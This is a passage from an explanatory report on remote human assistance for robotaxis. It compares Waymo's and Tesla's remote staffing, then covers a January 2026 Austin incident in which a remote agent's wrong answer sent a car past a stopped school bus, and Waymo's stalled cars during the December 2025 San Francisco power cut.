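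### How many cars each person helps

| | Waymo, February 2026 | Tesla, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | None in service; an unused tool moves a stopped car at 2 mph | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Remote staff on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Typical one-way delay | 150 milliseconds from US centers, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed |
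| How often staff help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo had a little over 3,000 cars in February, or about 43 for each agent on duty. This is a rough estimate from two numbers Waymo disclosed, since it listed the ratio of operators to vehicles among its trade secrets. The true ratio varies during the day because some cars are always parked or charging. Waymo's fleet has grown by about half since February, so the figure may no longer apply.

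Agents' hours can be compared with miles driven, so that parked cars don't affect the result. Waymo said its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. If about 70 agents were on duty around the clock, they worked 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven.

An empty driver's seat means that nobody in the car is ready to take the wheel, but the service may still rely on people elsewhere. The ratio of cars to remote agents shows how much remote labor it needs. A company could empty every driver's seat and still need about as many people as before if it employed one remote driver per car or followed each car with a staffed chase car. Waymo has 43 cars per agent, so its staff cannot be supervising each car the way a safety driver does.

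Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent does not show how often the cars need help. At that ratio, the cars could be getting an answer every three miles if each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time and the agents were never idle, or going hundreds of miles between answers if the agents were mostly waiting.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not very informative, because its cars usually resolve the question before an agent answers, and said that requests per mile had fallen materially. Waymo could meet its own objection by counting only the requests in which an agent's answer changed what the car did. Markey also asked what share of requests these made up, but Waymo did not disclose it.

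Markey also objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), no other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff. The Philippine staff need a Philippine driver's license, not an American one, and Waymo trains them in local road rules. A team in the United States handles crashes and other complex events.

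Connecting from the Philippines adds a tenth of a second of delay, which matters much less for agents who take several seconds to read a question and reply than it would if they were steering. Their knowledge of American traffic rules is the more serious concern, although the best-documented mistake so far came from an agent in Michigan.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. His office also announced forthcoming legislation that would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, delay, and what companies have to report.

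### A wrong answer at a school bus

The mistake happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, two months after Waymo updated its software for stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings.

The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

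Markey's office cited this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. In this case, though, the car had first asked remote staff about the thing it was unsure of, so it had little basis for rejecting their answer.

The agent's answer determined whether the car stayed or went, even though the agent was not steering. Koopman's argument that supplying the color of a traffic light amounts to driving applies here too. The error was partly due to the car's software, which would not have had to request help if it had recognized the signals with confidence.

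One precaution would be to keep the car stopped unless two agents agree that the signals are off. An agent who wrongly says they are off can put a child at risk, whereas the opposite mistake causes a short delay. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Too many questions at once

During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, remote staff answered confirmation requests from Waymo's cars too late. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks at dark traffic lights out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

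Adding cars makes the wait for help longer unless the company also adds agents or reduces the number of requests. For example, if 700 cars request help at the same moment and 70 agents take 30 seconds per answer, each agent has ten requests to handle and the last cars wait five minutes for an answer.

Traffic lights began to fail around noon, but Waymo says requests did not rise well above their usual level until about 5 p.m. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how often cars were stuck waiting for an agent.

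The delays could also affect other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency workers was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. This failure was separate from the slow answers to the cars, but it made those delays harder to work around because firefighters could not quickly reach anyone at Waymo.

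SFMTA acknowledged that its records cannot fully separate the effects of stopped robotaxis from those of the power cut. But Waymo had already had a warning during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called the same line five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timing supports this, since lights had been going dark for hours before the requests surged. Waymo now has an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but leaves more decisions at each intersection to the software.

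Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car may not be enough. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a law school center on technology, noted that staff may have to move the cars in a particular order. That is difficult if each request goes to whichever agent is available.

When remote help fails, someone has to go to the car. Emergency workers in San Francisco recorded at least four incidents that night in which they moved stopped robotaxis, while Waymo knew of two. At a later city hearing, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that Waymo apologized for the disruption and agreed with officials that companies rely too heavily on emergency workers to move disabled cars.
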